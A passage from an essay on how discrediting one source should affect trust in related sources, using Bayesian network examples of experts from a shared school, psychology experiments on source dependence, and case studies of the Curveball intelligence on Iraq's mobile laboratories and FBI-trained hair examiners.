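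*When is an example a counterexample?* (Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn 2013) retells Stalnaker's case with named witnesses. Somebody flips two fair coins and puts each in its own closed box. Alice reports that the coin in box 1 is heads, and Bert that the coin in box 2 is heads. Then Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, contradict them. Carla reports that the coin in box 1 is tails, and Dora that the coin in box 2 is tails. Finally Elmer, the most reliable of all, reports that the coin in box 1 is heads. Carla was evidently wrong, and the question is whether the hearer should still believe Dora.

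Stalnaker thinks the hearer should still believe Dora, since Elmer said nothing about the second box. But if the hearer took in Carla's and Dora's reports as a single piece of information, that both coins are tails, Elmer's report contradicts it. The postulate then requires her to reject all of it and believe Alice and Bert again. Dora loses her credibility only because she spoke at the same time as Carla. Stalnaker objects that new information which conflicts with earlier information "need not necessarily cast doubt on all of that information".

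Pacuit and colleagues reply that whether Dora's report remains credible depends on assumptions that the example leaves open. They construct several probabilistic models of it, the first of which treats the witnesses' errors as independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of a report being true are 10 to 1 for Alice and Bert, 100 to 1 for Carla and Dora, and 1,000 to 1 for Elmer. Dora's 100 to 1 for tails outweighs Bert's 10 to 1 for heads, leaving odds of 10 to 1 for tails. Elmer's report changes the hearer's mind about the first coin, but she remains about 90 per cent confident in Dora's answer about the second.

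In the second model, the reports in each pair to some extent "stand or fall together". With comparable numbers, the odds that Dora is right are 1,000 to 1 if Carla is right, but only 10 to 1 if Carla is wrong. The odds that Bert is right are 100 to 1 if Alice is right. Before Elmer speaks, the hearer is about 90 per cent confident that the second coin is tails. Elmer then contradicts Carla and confirms Alice. Dora's odds drop to 10 to 1 while Bert's are 100 to 1, so the hearer becomes about 90 per cent confident that the second coin is heads. Dora would still be a fairly good witness on her own, but she is now less credible than Bert, whom the hearer previously trusted less.

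A third model produces the same result without any correlation between Carla's errors and Dora's. Carla and Dora use the same method to inspect their coins. Elmer almost always defers to Carla unless he suspects a problem with her method, which he does only when both women are wrong. So when he contradicts Carla, he also gives indirect evidence against Dora. Pacuit and colleagues admit that they had to choose "rather gerrymandered" probabilities to make this work. But people do sometimes learn that a source is wrong from someone who would have objected only if the problem were more widespread. For example, an inspector might ignore isolated errors and report a clerk only when the whole office is using old timetables.

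Pacuit and colleagues conclude that Stalnaker's case is better seen as a failure to apply the theory in enough detail than as a counterexample to it. They complain that he never explained what kind of independence he meant, since "independent" might describe witnesses who report separately but whose reliability is still correlated. This seems a little harsh. Stalnaker did say that the sources were independent and that he would still believe one report if he learned that the other was wrong, which fits only the first model well.

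The two sides disagree mostly about what the example shows about the AGM theory, and are quite close on whether to believe Dora. Stalnaker argued that little of substance can be said about repeated changes of belief without representing what the hearer knows about her sources, and Pacuit and colleagues' models add that kind of information. The hearer has no reason to stop believing Dora if Carla was wrong because the light was bad over her box, since Dora was looking into a different one. But if Carla was wrong because she had learned a bad method for inspecting coins, the hearer needs to know whether Dora learned the same method.

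## Experts trained at the same school

Carla and Dora might have learned to inspect coins from the same teacher. Many experts are connected in this way, because a single university, laboratory or two-week course can train a large share of a profession, as the FBI did with hair examiners. Afterwards they work separately and may never meet. But if one turns out to be bad at the job, the hearer has some reason to doubt the training, and so to doubt everyone else who received it.

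Madsen and colleagues gave participants in their experiments a case like this. A news programme interviews three economists, who are each completely certain that the UK stock market will crash within six months. The viewer then learns that all three studied at the same school and accept the same economic theories.

### A network with a school in it

A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and a table of probabilities for each variable. In the network for the three economists, two arrows lead into each economist's report, one from the state of the market and one from that economist's reliability. So far, this is the Bovens–Hartmann model with several independent witnesses, in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one guesses.

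The economists' shared background adds the quality of their school to the diagram, with an arrow to each economist's reliability. No arrows connect the economists, since they have not conferred. The school affects what they say only by making them better or worse economists, and a good school can still produce a bad economist.

The arrows show what influences what, but a hearer can also reason in the opposite direction. Rain makes a lawn wet, so a wet lawn is evidence of rain. In the same way, a bad economist is evidence of a bad school, and a bad school is a reason to doubt its other graduates.

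### Doubt passing through the school

Suppose the school is good with probability 0.8. Economist A is reliable with probability 0.95 if the school is good and 0.3 if it is bad. For economist B the figures are 0.8 and 0.2. The hearer's initial trust in each is therefore:

P(A reliable) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82

P(B reliable) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

She now learns that A is unreliable. Either the school is good and A is one of its rare failures, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, or the school is bad and A is typical of it, which had a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Hence:

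P(school good, given A unreliable) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.14) = 0.22

P(B reliable, given A unreliable) = 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.2 = 0.33

She used to think that B was probably reliable, and now she thinks he probably isn't, although nobody has checked anything B has done.

The hearer trusted B less than A and now trusts him even less, as the principle requires. But the drop doesn't depend on the ranking. If she had learned instead that B was unreliable, the probability that the school is good would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, and her trust in A would also have fallen, from 0.82 to about 0.63. The effect is smaller in this direction because even a good school fails with people like B one time in five, so B's failure is weaker evidence against the school than A's.

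A formula gives the size of the fall. Write g for the probability that the school is good, dA for the difference that a good school makes to A's chance of being reliable (here 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65), and dB for the difference it makes to B's (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6). Then:

Fall in trust in B = g(1 − g) × dA × dB / P(A unreliable) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.65 × 0.6 / 0.18 = 0.35

B loses no credibility if any term in the numerator is zero. That happens if the hearer is already certain how good the school is, or if the school made no difference to A or to B. The table keeps the hearer's initial trust in B at 0.68 and changes only how much B depends on the school.

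| B's chance of being reliable if the school is good | If it is bad | Trust in B before the finding about A | Trust in B after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

In the third row, B attended the school but learned his economics somewhere else, so the finding about A lowers the hearer's opinion of the school without changing B's credibility. In the last row, B might be someone who walked out because he thought the school's methods were worthless. A's failure suggests that B judged the methods correctly, which makes B more credible.

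The calculation assumes that the hearer learns only that A is unreliable, but the reason for his failure also matters. If she learns that he was drunk during the interview, and graduates of good and bad schools are equally likely to drink, the probability that the school is good stays at 0.8 and B's reliability stays at 0.68. If she learns that A misread the data in a way the school teaches, she has almost direct evidence that the school is bad, and B's reliability will fall towards 0.2.

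A milder finding about A does less harm to B's credibility. If it lowers the hearer's trust in A only from 0.82 to 0.5, her trust in B falls to 0.54. The records of other graduates also matter. If she knows that C, who had the same chances as A, is reliable, A's failure leaves her trust in B at about 0.49 instead of 0.33. With two such classmates, it is 0.64, close to where it started. So a hearer who discovers one bad graduate should find out how the others have done before she dismisses the school. Investigating the school itself would be better still. Once she knows for certain whether it is good, A's failure no longer affects her trust in B, which is 0.8 if the school is good and 0.2 if it is not.

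### Agreement among graduates of one school

The shared school also changes what the hearer should make of the economists' agreement. Suppose all three have B's chances of being reliable, the probability of a crash is 0.3, and a guesser predicts a crash half the time. If the school is good, each economist predicts a real crash with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and predicts one that isn't coming with probability 0.1. If the school is bad, the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. So:

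P(three predictions, given a crash) = 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.6³ = 0.626

P(three predictions, given no crash) = 0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 0.4³ = 0.0136

Bayes' rule then gives the second row of the table. The first row assumes three separate schools, each of them good with probability 0.8.

| What the hearer knows about the schools | Belief in the crash | Trust in each economist |
|---|---|---|
| Three different schools, quality unknown | 0.98 | 0.80 |
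| One school, quality unknown | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| One school, and it is good | 0.997 | 0.89 |
| One school, and it is bad | 0.59 | 0.20 |

Learning that the economists share a school lowers her belief in the crash, because a bad school could have made all three guessers. But it slightly raises her trust in the economists. Their agreement is evidence that the school is good (the probability rises from 0.80 to 0.89), and a good school makes each of them more likely to be reliable. Her trust rises only if the claim is not too far-fetched. If a crash had a prior probability of 0.05, her trust in each economist would be 0.72 with separate schools and 0.60 with a shared one.

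### How people respond to a shared school

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, first tried the scenario on 100 people. The participants read that a market crash (a fall of more than 30 per cent) had historically occurred in 5 per cent of six-month periods. They estimated the probability of a crash and the reliability of economists, and revised both estimates as each of the three economists made the same prediction. In a second scenario, three biologists predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow by more than 10 per cent in five years. Participants read that the chance of such growth had historically been 85 per cent. Finally, they considered one ending in which the experts' shared school had a very good reputation and another in which it had a reputation for sloppy teaching and outdated methods.

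| Average estimate | After three reports | If the school was good | If the school was bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crash | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Reliability of the economists | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Probability of salmon growth | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Reliability of the biologists | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Participants had given a crash a probability of 0.29 at the start, so news of the bad school reversed nearly all of the increase that three confident economists had produced. Such news did less to weaken the belief about salmon, which most participants had held before any biologist spoke.

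In their 2020 paper, Madsen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 new participants, half of whom read about a good school and half about a bad one. (In one passage everyone reads about both, but this looks like a leftover from the 2018 version.) They reported the results as Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are if there is a real difference than if there is none.

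Trust in the economists followed the U-shaped path that the Bovens–Hartmann model predicts. It started at 0.60, fell after the first economist predicted a crash (Bayes factor about 10,900), and recovered as the second and third agreed (Bayes factor over 100 billion). Belief in the crash rose even after the first report, just as the clerk's yes made the traveller more confident of the ferry but less confident of the clerk. Trust in the biologists, who predicted something likely, rose a little without first falling.

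The participants also revised their opinion of the first economist, although he had said nothing further. By the end they trusted him as much as the other two. People therefore change their minds about one source because of what they learn from others, which is necessary for doubt to spread from one source to another.

News of the bad school lowered trust in the experts in both scenarios. News of the good school lowered it only for the economists, and by less. With the figures used above, the Bovens–Hartmann network instead predicts that learning the school is good should raise trust from 0.80 to 0.89. Perhaps the participants were reacting to the statement that the economists all subscribed to the same theories, which makes their three forecasts look more like one forecast repeated. That would be a good reason to doubt the crash, but a weaker one to doubt the economists.

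In a second experiment, with another 100 people, 51 participants read that the experts had attended the same school but were not told whether its reputation was good or bad. The other 49 read that the experts had attended different schools. The dip and recovery appeared again, with Bayes factors of about 350 and 73,000. Participants in the shared-school group then lowered their trust in the economists (Bayes factor 105) and their belief in the crash (23), while the data from the other group favoured no change in either. The results for the biologists were similar.

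Madsen and colleagues conclude that people respond appropriately to the mere possibility of a common cause. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the individual Bayes factors. In the crash scenario, one group showed a fall and the other showed no clear fall, but a direct comparison found no clear difference between the groups. In the salmon scenario the groups did differ, but the Bayes factor for trust in the biologists was only about 4.

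It is also doubtful that participants should have lowered their trust. Madsen and colleagues write that Bayesian models predict a fall in both belief and trust. The fall in belief is expected, but in the worked example above, trust in each economist rises slightly when the hearer learns that they attended the same school, whose quality is unknown. For a likely claim, such as the one about salmon, trust rises more. The participants may have lowered their trust because the wording raised the possibility of bad teaching, which they had not considered. If so, they were right to trust the experts less, but because of that possibility rather than the shared schooling itself.

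### Discrediting one expert instead of the school

These experiments test what people do when they learn about a shared background, not when they discredit one expert. The experimenters told participants about the school, so participants only had to reason from the school to its graduates. Someone who discredits A has to reason from A to the school, and then from the school to B. People might be good at the second step but never think of the first.

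In another, more relevant experiment, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2019), in *Reasoning about dissent*, used the same two scenarios with 100 participants, but had the third expert contradict the other two. When the third economist denied that a crash was coming, trust in the first economist fell again, and participants ended up trusting all three about equally. In the salmon scenario, the dissenter lost the most trust. Participants rated the reliability of the biologist who denied that the population would grow at 0.49, and that of the other two at 0.71 and 0.72.

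But contradiction is not the same as discrediting, because when two economists predict a crash and a third denies it, participants don't know who is wrong. The first economist's loss of credibility can also be explained without the shared school. The third economist's denial makes a crash seem less likely, and that alone lowers trust in anyone who predicted one. Participants learned about the shared school only after hearing the dissent, so it cannot have affected how far the loss of credibility spread.

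In a direct test, researchers would tell some participants that A and B trained at the same school and others that they trained at different schools. They would then discredit A, telling some participants in each group that he used a faulty method from his training and the rest that he was drunk, and ask everyone how reliable B is. The network predicts a large fall in trust in B only when A and B share a school and A's training was at fault. If participants also trusted B less in the other conditions, they would be wrongly applying something like the general principle. None of the experiments described here used this design.

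### Wanting an independent source, then not using it

People may know that dependence matters and still not allow for it. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025) asked participants to imagine investigating a warehouse fire for an insurance company. The researchers analysed the answers of 465 people, though the paper's figures of 480 recruits and 35 exclusions would leave 445.

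The investigation starts with an even chance that the fire was arson. Eric, a forensic investigator with thirty years' experience, examines an oil-soaked rag and concludes that it was. Two equally experienced investigators can also report, Robert, who has read Eric's report, and Jimmy, who has not. Different groups of participants read different accounts of whether Robert and Jimmy worked for Eric's company or for other companies, whether they examined the same evidence as Eric or something else, such as the wiring or the gas pipes, and whether they agreed with him.

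Most participants said they would rather see Jimmy's report. This preference was strongest when the investigators shared a company and evidence with Eric. It disappeared when they came from different companies and examined different evidence, and more people then thought the two reports would be equally valuable. This seems fairly sensible, since reading Eric's report on the rag is less likely to influence someone who is checking gas pipes.

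Yet participants did not change their beliefs about the fire more after reading Jimmy's report than after reading Robert's. Their beliefs changed according to whether the second investigator agreed with Eric. Madsen and colleagues suggest that their design may partly explain this, because everyone read Robert's report first and then had to imagine they hadn't seen it when they judged Jimmy's. They also point out that few people have any experience of investigating fires.

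When rating the investigators' reliability, participants penalised Jimmy more than Robert for contradicting Eric, although Madsen and colleagues had expected them to consider Jimmy, the independent source, more reliable. The participants' judgement may have been reasonable, because Robert knew Eric's conclusion and rejected it anyway, so he presumably had a reason. Jimmy might have changed his mind if he had seen what Eric wrote.

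Working for the same company mattered least of all the things the experiment varied. This suggests that people may not notice when doubt about one colleague should extend to another, but a common employer is a much weaker link than common training. In its review of earlier studies, *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* (Young, Madsen and de-Wit, 2024) cites work by Hugo Mercier and Helena Miton on restaurant recommendations. Mercier and Miton found that people discounted recommendations from sources who shared information or intentions, but in two attempts they found no evidence that people discounted sources who shared ways of thinking, which is mostly what experts from the same school share.

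### When hearers disagree about who is dependent

In all the examples so far, the hearer knew which school each expert had attended. Two hearers with different beliefs about this can hear the same testimony and change their views in opposite directions.

Young and colleagues showed this with 351 British participants, who read about politicians accused of scandals such as tax evasion or bullying staff. For each politician, three commentators thought the accusation was true and three thought it was false. One trio had very similar backgrounds, ideologies and sources of information, while the other trio's members differed in all three. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 before hearing from any commentators and again after each trio.

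A varied trio of commentators moved participants an average of 9.3 points towards its opinion, and a uniform trio only 3.9. When the politician's defenders were the uniform trio, participants ended up 2.9 points more convinced of his guilt than at the start. When his accusers were the uniform trio, participants ended up 8.0 points less convinced, even though the six opinions were the same.

The experimenters told participants which trio was more uniform. Outside an experiment, hearers have to judge this for themselves, and Young and colleagues argue that even a perfectly rational hearer will tend to see more dependence among people she disagrees with. They add a variable to the Bovens–Hartmann network for whether the sources' reliability comes from a shared factor or from separate ones. If the factor is shared, either all three sources are reliable or all three are guessing.

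Suppose a hearer thinks three sources are equally likely to be dependent or independent, and also sets the other unknown probabilities in the network at 0.5. All three sources then make the same claim. If she had given the claim a probability of 0.9 beforehand, the probability that the sources are dependent rises from 0.5 to 0.57. If she had given it 0.1, the probability of dependence rises to 0.67. Three independent sources would seldom all make the same mistake, so someone who thinks the claim is false has more reason to suspect a common cause.

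This makes discrediting a source riskier than the calculation with A and B suggests. If two viewers learn that A is unreliable and neither knows where B studied, the viewer who already disbelieved both economists is more likely to assume that they share a background and discard B too. The viewer who agreed with them will tend to treat A as an isolated case. The two viewers end up further apart even though both applied the same rule correctly.

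### Experts who talk to one another

The school network assumes that the economists never discuss their views with each other. But most experts in a field read the same journals, attend the same conferences and argue with each other for decades. Pilditch and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks, in their present form, cannot represent people who all talk to one another.

One obstacle is that the arrows in a Bayesian network must not form a loop, as they would if A and B influenced each other. There may be ways round this, such as treating A's opinion on Monday and his opinion on Tuesday as separate items in the diagram. But a hearer seldom knows who has talked to whom, and exact calculation becomes practically impossible as the number of people grows. Computer simulations of social networks therefore tend to assume that each person's sources are independent. As a result, the simulated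 people count the same evidence more than once and become too confident.

Pilditch and colleagues think the more serious problem arises even without any loops, and illustrate it with an example involving three friends. Alex and Jessie each say that there will be a storm tomorrow, and each relies on a weather report that is right 80 per cent of the time. A hearer who initially thought a storm was 50 per cent likely raises her estimate to 68 per cent after hearing Alex. After hearing Jessie as well, she raises it to 82 per cent if the two friends used different weather reports, but only to 76 per cent if they used the same one. The network correctly allows for their dependence.

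Now suppose she hears only from Danny, who has talked to both Alex and Jessie. To include Danny in the network, she has to specify how he responds to what he hears. Pilditch and colleagues assume that he predicts a storm with probability 0.7 if Alex and Jessie both did, 0.5 if they disagreed and 0.3 if neither did. When Danny predicts a storm, her belief rises to about 57 per cent, whether or not Alex and Jessie used the same weather report. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that the network can reflect the dependence only if she works out its effect herself and writes it into Danny's probabilities, but she wanted the network to calculate that effect for her.

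That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends on the probabilities they chose for Danny. Each friend who predicts a storm makes Danny 20 percentage points more likely to predict one, so his overall chance of predicting a storm depends only on the average number of such predictions he hears, which sharing a weather report doesn't change. If Danny instead passed on a warning only when both friends had given one, the network would produce 82 per cent and 76 per cent again, with no adjustment by the hearer. So these networks can carry some information about dependence through an intermediary.

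But Pilditch and colleagues are right that Danny's probabilities describe what he does, and the network contains nothing about what he believes or ought to believe. If he asks Alex and Jessie where they got their information and discounts their agreement accordingly, the hearer has to know that already and add it to the network herself. She can't realistically do this for a whole profession whose members all make such allowances for each other.

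The fall in B's reliability from 0.68 to 0.33 is therefore correct only if the school is the economists' sole connection. The hearer has more reason to doubt B if he has also been listening to A at conferences for twenty years, and less if he has spent those years telling A he is wrong. The network includes the school but not these other interactions, so it gives the same answer in both cases.

In practice, it helps most when sources give details. In an example from Pilditch and colleagues, Sue, Janice and Steve each say that John saw a bear in the neighbourhood at ten on Tuesday night, so the hearer knows there was one sighting. If each says only that "someone saw a bear", she may think there were three. Economists can give similar detail by naming the model behind a forecast. If A is discredited because his model was bad, a hearer who knows which model B used can check whether it was the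 same one, instead of guessing from where B went to school.

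## Four sources on Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories

On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had laboratories on trucks and railway wagons for producing biological weapons. His main source was an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball. According to the transcript in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, Powell said Curveball's account "has been corroborated by other sources" and described three of them.

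Curveball had made up his account. Analysts had relied far less on the other three sources, so if the principle being tested is right, exposing him should have lowered trust in all of them. Two official inquiries published enough about the four men to check this: the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the Silberman–Robb commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of a report to the President. Officials removed classified passages from both before publication, and the gaps matter most for one of the four men.

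### What the four men had reported

Powell's descriptions made the four accounts sound more alike than they were.

| Source | What Powell said | What the source had told intelligence officers |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball, a chemical engineer | He supervised a mobile plant, saw it running, and was there when an accident killed 12 technicians in 1998 | Iraq had built seven mobile production units, and one was producing biological agents as early as 1997 |
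| A civil engineer | He confirmed that there were transportable facilities on trailers | Facilities on trailers at an armaments factory produced biological weapons |
| The "rail-car source" | Iraq had made mobile production systems on trailers and rail cars | Iraq had made mobile systems for producing single-cell protein, which could also produce biological agents |
| An Iraqi major | He confirmed that Iraq had mobile research laboratories as well as the production facilities | Iraq decided in 1996 to set up mobile research laboratories, but he did not know exactly what they researched |

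The detail about single-cell protein comes from a paper the CIA published in May 2003, three months after the speech. Single-cell protein consists of microbes grown as food or animal feed, so the equipment for making it has a lot in common with equipment for growing bacteria as a weapon. By the paper's account, only Curveball and the civil engineer had described mobile plants for making biological weapons.

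Curveball was the source of about 100 reports. The commission attributes one report on mobile facilities to each of the other sources. The Senate committee attributes eight to the rail-car source, and neither body explains the difference.

Curveball also claimed the best access, saying he had worked on the project himself. The major had served in Iraqi intelligence, which he said was helping to acquire the laboratories. The civil engineer described partly underground buildings behind a fence, where staff wore protective gear and nobody with open sores could enter. Neither inquiry published any explanation of how the civil engineer or the rail-car source got their information, or any sign that the other three sources had spoken to Curveball.

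### Why analysts believed Curveball

Germany's intelligence service questioned Curveball but refused to let the Americans do so. It passed his information to the Defense HUMINT Service, which collects intelligence from human sources for the Pentagon. An official there told the commission that the service was only a "conduit" and that analysts were responsible for deciding whether to believe Curveball. But analysts who never met him could judge only whether his reports were consistent and technically plausible.

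Only one American official, a Pentagon specialist on loan to the CIA, met Curveball before the war. In May 2000 the specialist found him badly hung over and speaking excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn a German representative privately told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, and warned that the Germans would deny this in public.

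At a CIA meeting in December 2002, a group chief from the same division argued that nobody had vetted Curveball properly. A CIA analyst who specialised in Iraqi biological weapons replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source. The analyst seems to have won the argument. Former officials disagree about how far up the CIA the doubts went after that, but the commission found no evidence that anyone passed them on to Powell.

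### The major

The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, brought the major to the Pentagon's attention in February 2002. The officer who debriefed him thought that he had embellished much of his story and that someone had coached him. The report that went out in March omitted these concerns. It described him as a new source "who is considered reliable" and said he had passed a lie detector test.

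Both inquiries agree that the Pentagon issued a fabrication notice about the major in May 2002, nine months before Powell's speech. The CIA and a foreign service had also concluded that he was a fabricator. But Defense HUMINT did not recall his report or attach the notice to it electronically, so an analyst who opened the report had to recognise the source and remember the notice. By July the major's claims were appearing in intelligence papers again, and in October they were in the National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons.

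A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two of the meetings to check Powell's speech. He told the Senate committee that he had not realised the major in the speech was the man the notice was about. The Pentagon specialist did realise, and the day before the speech he wrote in an e-mail to a CIA official that this source "was deemed a fabricator". The CIA official took this for hyperbole and assumed that the analysts would have known about any formal notice.

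### The civil engineer and the rail-car source

The specialist's e-mail also criticised the civil engineer. Nobody had evaluated his reliability, his account contained inconsistencies, and the report had not received "much credence" when it came out in June 2001. Analysts had also failed to find his transportable facility on satellite images.

In October 2003 he contradicted his own report. CIA analysts asked Defense HUMINT to find out why, but the commission never learned of an answer. Without one, his credibility remains partly unsettled, because people sometimes retract true statements out of fear or self-interest, and American troops had occupied Iraq six months earlier. But the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons after the invasion, found no evidence of mobile production plants, so his retraction is probably closer to the truth than his report.

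Much less is public about the rail-car source. Officials blacked out almost all of the section of the Senate report that appears to concern him. The surviving part quotes a polygraph expert on whether a truthful person can fail the test, which suggests that the source had failed one and that somebody had defended him. The specialist wrote in the e-mail that "He sure didn't corroborate" Curveball's information. This remark comes between the comments on the civil engineer and the major, which suggests that it refers to the rail-car source. The commission calls all three supporting sources "problematic", but its public text does not explain what was wrong with this one. CIA analysts had nevertheless cited him as a reason for believing Curveball.

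### How the weaker reports came to count as corroboration

In December 2000 the agencies attributed the mobile plants to "a single source", but the October 2002 Estimate attributed them to multiple sources. The commission concluded that this gave policymakers a false impression of how broad the evidence was, because the agencies still relied almost entirely on Curveball. In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004), the Senate committee describes a "layering effect" in parts of the Estimate, where analysts built new judgements on old ones and left out the uncertainties in the old ones.

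The appearance of several sources also protected Curveball from scrutiny. The CIA division chief who heard the German warning thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed there was other evidence. He could not imagine that the case for mobile plants depended on Curveball alone.

Two independent witnesses who agree make each other more credible, as the ferry witnesses did. But each should gain only from the credibility the other had on his own. If analysts believe the civil engineer because he agrees with Curveball, and then believe Curveball more because a credible civil engineer agrees with him, they have counted one agreement twice. Analysts may have done something like this. After recalling how little credence the civil engineer's report had received in 2001, the Pentagon specialist asked, "Why now?" The report had not improved, so the most likely answer is that analysts had become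 more confident in Curveball.

A CIA memorandum of 20 December 2002 gave further reasons for trusting Curveball, but most were weaker than they looked. Several foreign services had judged him credible, but apparently on the basis of the same debriefings. Technical intelligence confirmed that some of the buildings he described existed, although the group chief had objected that this showed only that he had been there. The memorandum also claimed that American contractors had successfully replicated his design, but even a working copy would have shown only that he could describe a plausible machine. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg's conclusion that no such replication took place and that there were apparently only drawings.

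Some of the memorandum's evidence was clearly independent of Curveball. United Nations inspectors had obtained Iraqi documents about "mobile fermentation" in the mid-1990s, but these showed only that Iraq had considered the idea.

Analysts explained away the evidence against their sources. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trailers supposedly used, and analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. When the civil engineer's facility did not appear in the images, they assumed that Iraq was hiding it. If analysts would have believed these men whatever the images showed, the images could not provide much support for the men's accounts.

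A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that a mobile programme was "very appealing" to American experts because they already thought biological weapons programmes were moving towards small, mobile facilities. This resembles the expectation-based updating described earlier, but analysts also used Curveball's reports to strengthen the expectation they judged him by.

The circularity continued after the invasion. Coalition forces captured two trailers, which the CIA identified as probable mobile weapons plants. Broad (2003) reported in the *New York Times* that officials were confident mainly because the trailers resembled what the Iraqi sources had described. When officials showed Curveball photographs of the trailers, he recognised components. The trailers seemed to confirm Curveball's story, but officials had taken them for weapons plants largely because of that story. The Iraq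 Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for producing hydrogen.

### What each report was worth without Curveball

The major's report did not become less credible when the CIA gave up on Curveball in 2004, because a fabrication notice had already discredited it in May 2002 for reasons unrelated to Curveball. After that notice, analysts should have dropped any trust they had placed in Curveball because they initially thought the major corroborated him.

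The notice was also evidence that an Iraqi exile could invent a story about mobile laboratories, so it should have made further such stories less convincing. The CIA's post-war investigations found no connection between Curveball and the Iraqi National Congress, so he and the major probably did not coordinate their accounts. But they could have told similar stories without coordinating, because the idea of a mobile laboratory is much less specific than the number of a lottery ticket. The group chief had already asked whether Curveball could have taken some of his knowledge from public sources.

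The civil engineer comes closest to a source who lost only corroboration when Curveball was discredited. If he had never retracted his report, analysts would have been left with an unevaluated source and an inconsistent story, which is roughly what they had in 2001. They would have had some reason to trust his report slightly less than they did then. The CIA came to suspect that Curveball had lied to obtain asylum, and the civil engineer, also an asylum seeker, may have had the same motive. Defense HUMINT had also handled both men's reports, and it had not vetted Curveball. But the civil engineer's own retraction was a much stronger reason for doubt than either, and it came seven months before the agencies withdrew Curveball's reports.

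Exposing Curveball mainly changed what the rail-car source's report meant. A mobile system for producing protein is evidence of a weapons programme only if there is some reason to think Iraq was using it for weapons, and Curveball had supplied much of that reason. Without him, the rail-car source could have been entirely truthful about what he knew and still have provided little evidence of weapons. Even if his description of the equipment was independent of Curveball's, the inference that it was for weapons depended largely on Curveball.

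A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that without Curveball, one could honestly say only that Iraq would have a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy components for one. The Iraq Survey Group's search then counted against even the possibility that such a programme existed. This was a rebutting defeater for everyone who had claimed that there were mobile weapons plants, and it would have applied equally if Curveball had been honest but mistaken.

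### What the agencies withdrew

The CIA was slow to abandon Curveball. In September 2003 its analysts learned that his office in Iraq had fired him in 1995, the year he said it had started the secret programme. His family said he was out of the country when the fatal accident supposedly happened. By the end of October the analysts investigating him had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that his reporting was "all false". But senior managers wanted the Survey Group to finish its work before the CIA abandoned him, and they were still trying to get direct access to him.

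The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. In May it formally declared his reporting a fabrication, and the CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all of it. In September the Iraq Survey Group's *ISG Investigation of Iraq's Reported Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Capability* (2004) more mildly called his reliability "highly questionable".

The agencies handled the supporting reports differently. When the commission reported in March 2005, Defense HUMINT had not recalled or corrected the civil engineer's report, although he had contradicted it 17 months earlier. Defense HUMINT had also never recalled the major's report, despite the fabrication notice. The commission's public text mentions no recall of the rail-car source's report, so that report's official status is unclear.

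By then, Defense HUMINT had changed its procedure so that it would reissue a fabricator's reports with the notice attached. But the agencies still had no system for tracing which finished papers relied on which source. This made it hard to undo the effects of a bad source, especially one as influential as Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, the commission found that he had affected assessments even in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge.

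The CIA did better, though very late, with the claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. In March 2003 it accepted that documents describing the deal were forgeries, and in April it recalled three reports that depended on them. It then reassessed the claim without those reports, and in June it told its director that there was no longer enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. Some of the other reports about African uranium were bad for reasons unrelated to the forgeries. According to one, a large quantity was in a warehouse in Benin, but an American officer who went there saw only what appeared to be bales of cotton.

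## FBI hair examiners and the state examiners they trained

The FBI trained many American hair examiners, whereas nobody seems to have coached the Iraqi sources, except perhaps the major. For 25 years it ran short courses for state and local examiners who compared hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects. In April 2015 it admitted that its own examiners had overstated this kind of evidence in nearly all the trials it had checked. Someone who had trusted the FBI's laboratory more than a state police laboratory, and who applied the principle, would then have to trust the state examiners less.

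### What a microscope can show about a hair

An examiner takes around 50 hairs from a known person and compares them under a microscope with a hair from the crime scene. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison* lists the main features as the scales on the outside, the core down the middle and the pigment in between. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023), a study for the National Registry of Exonerations, divides the work into two steps. The examiner first decides whether the hairs are "consistent", and then has to explain what that means.

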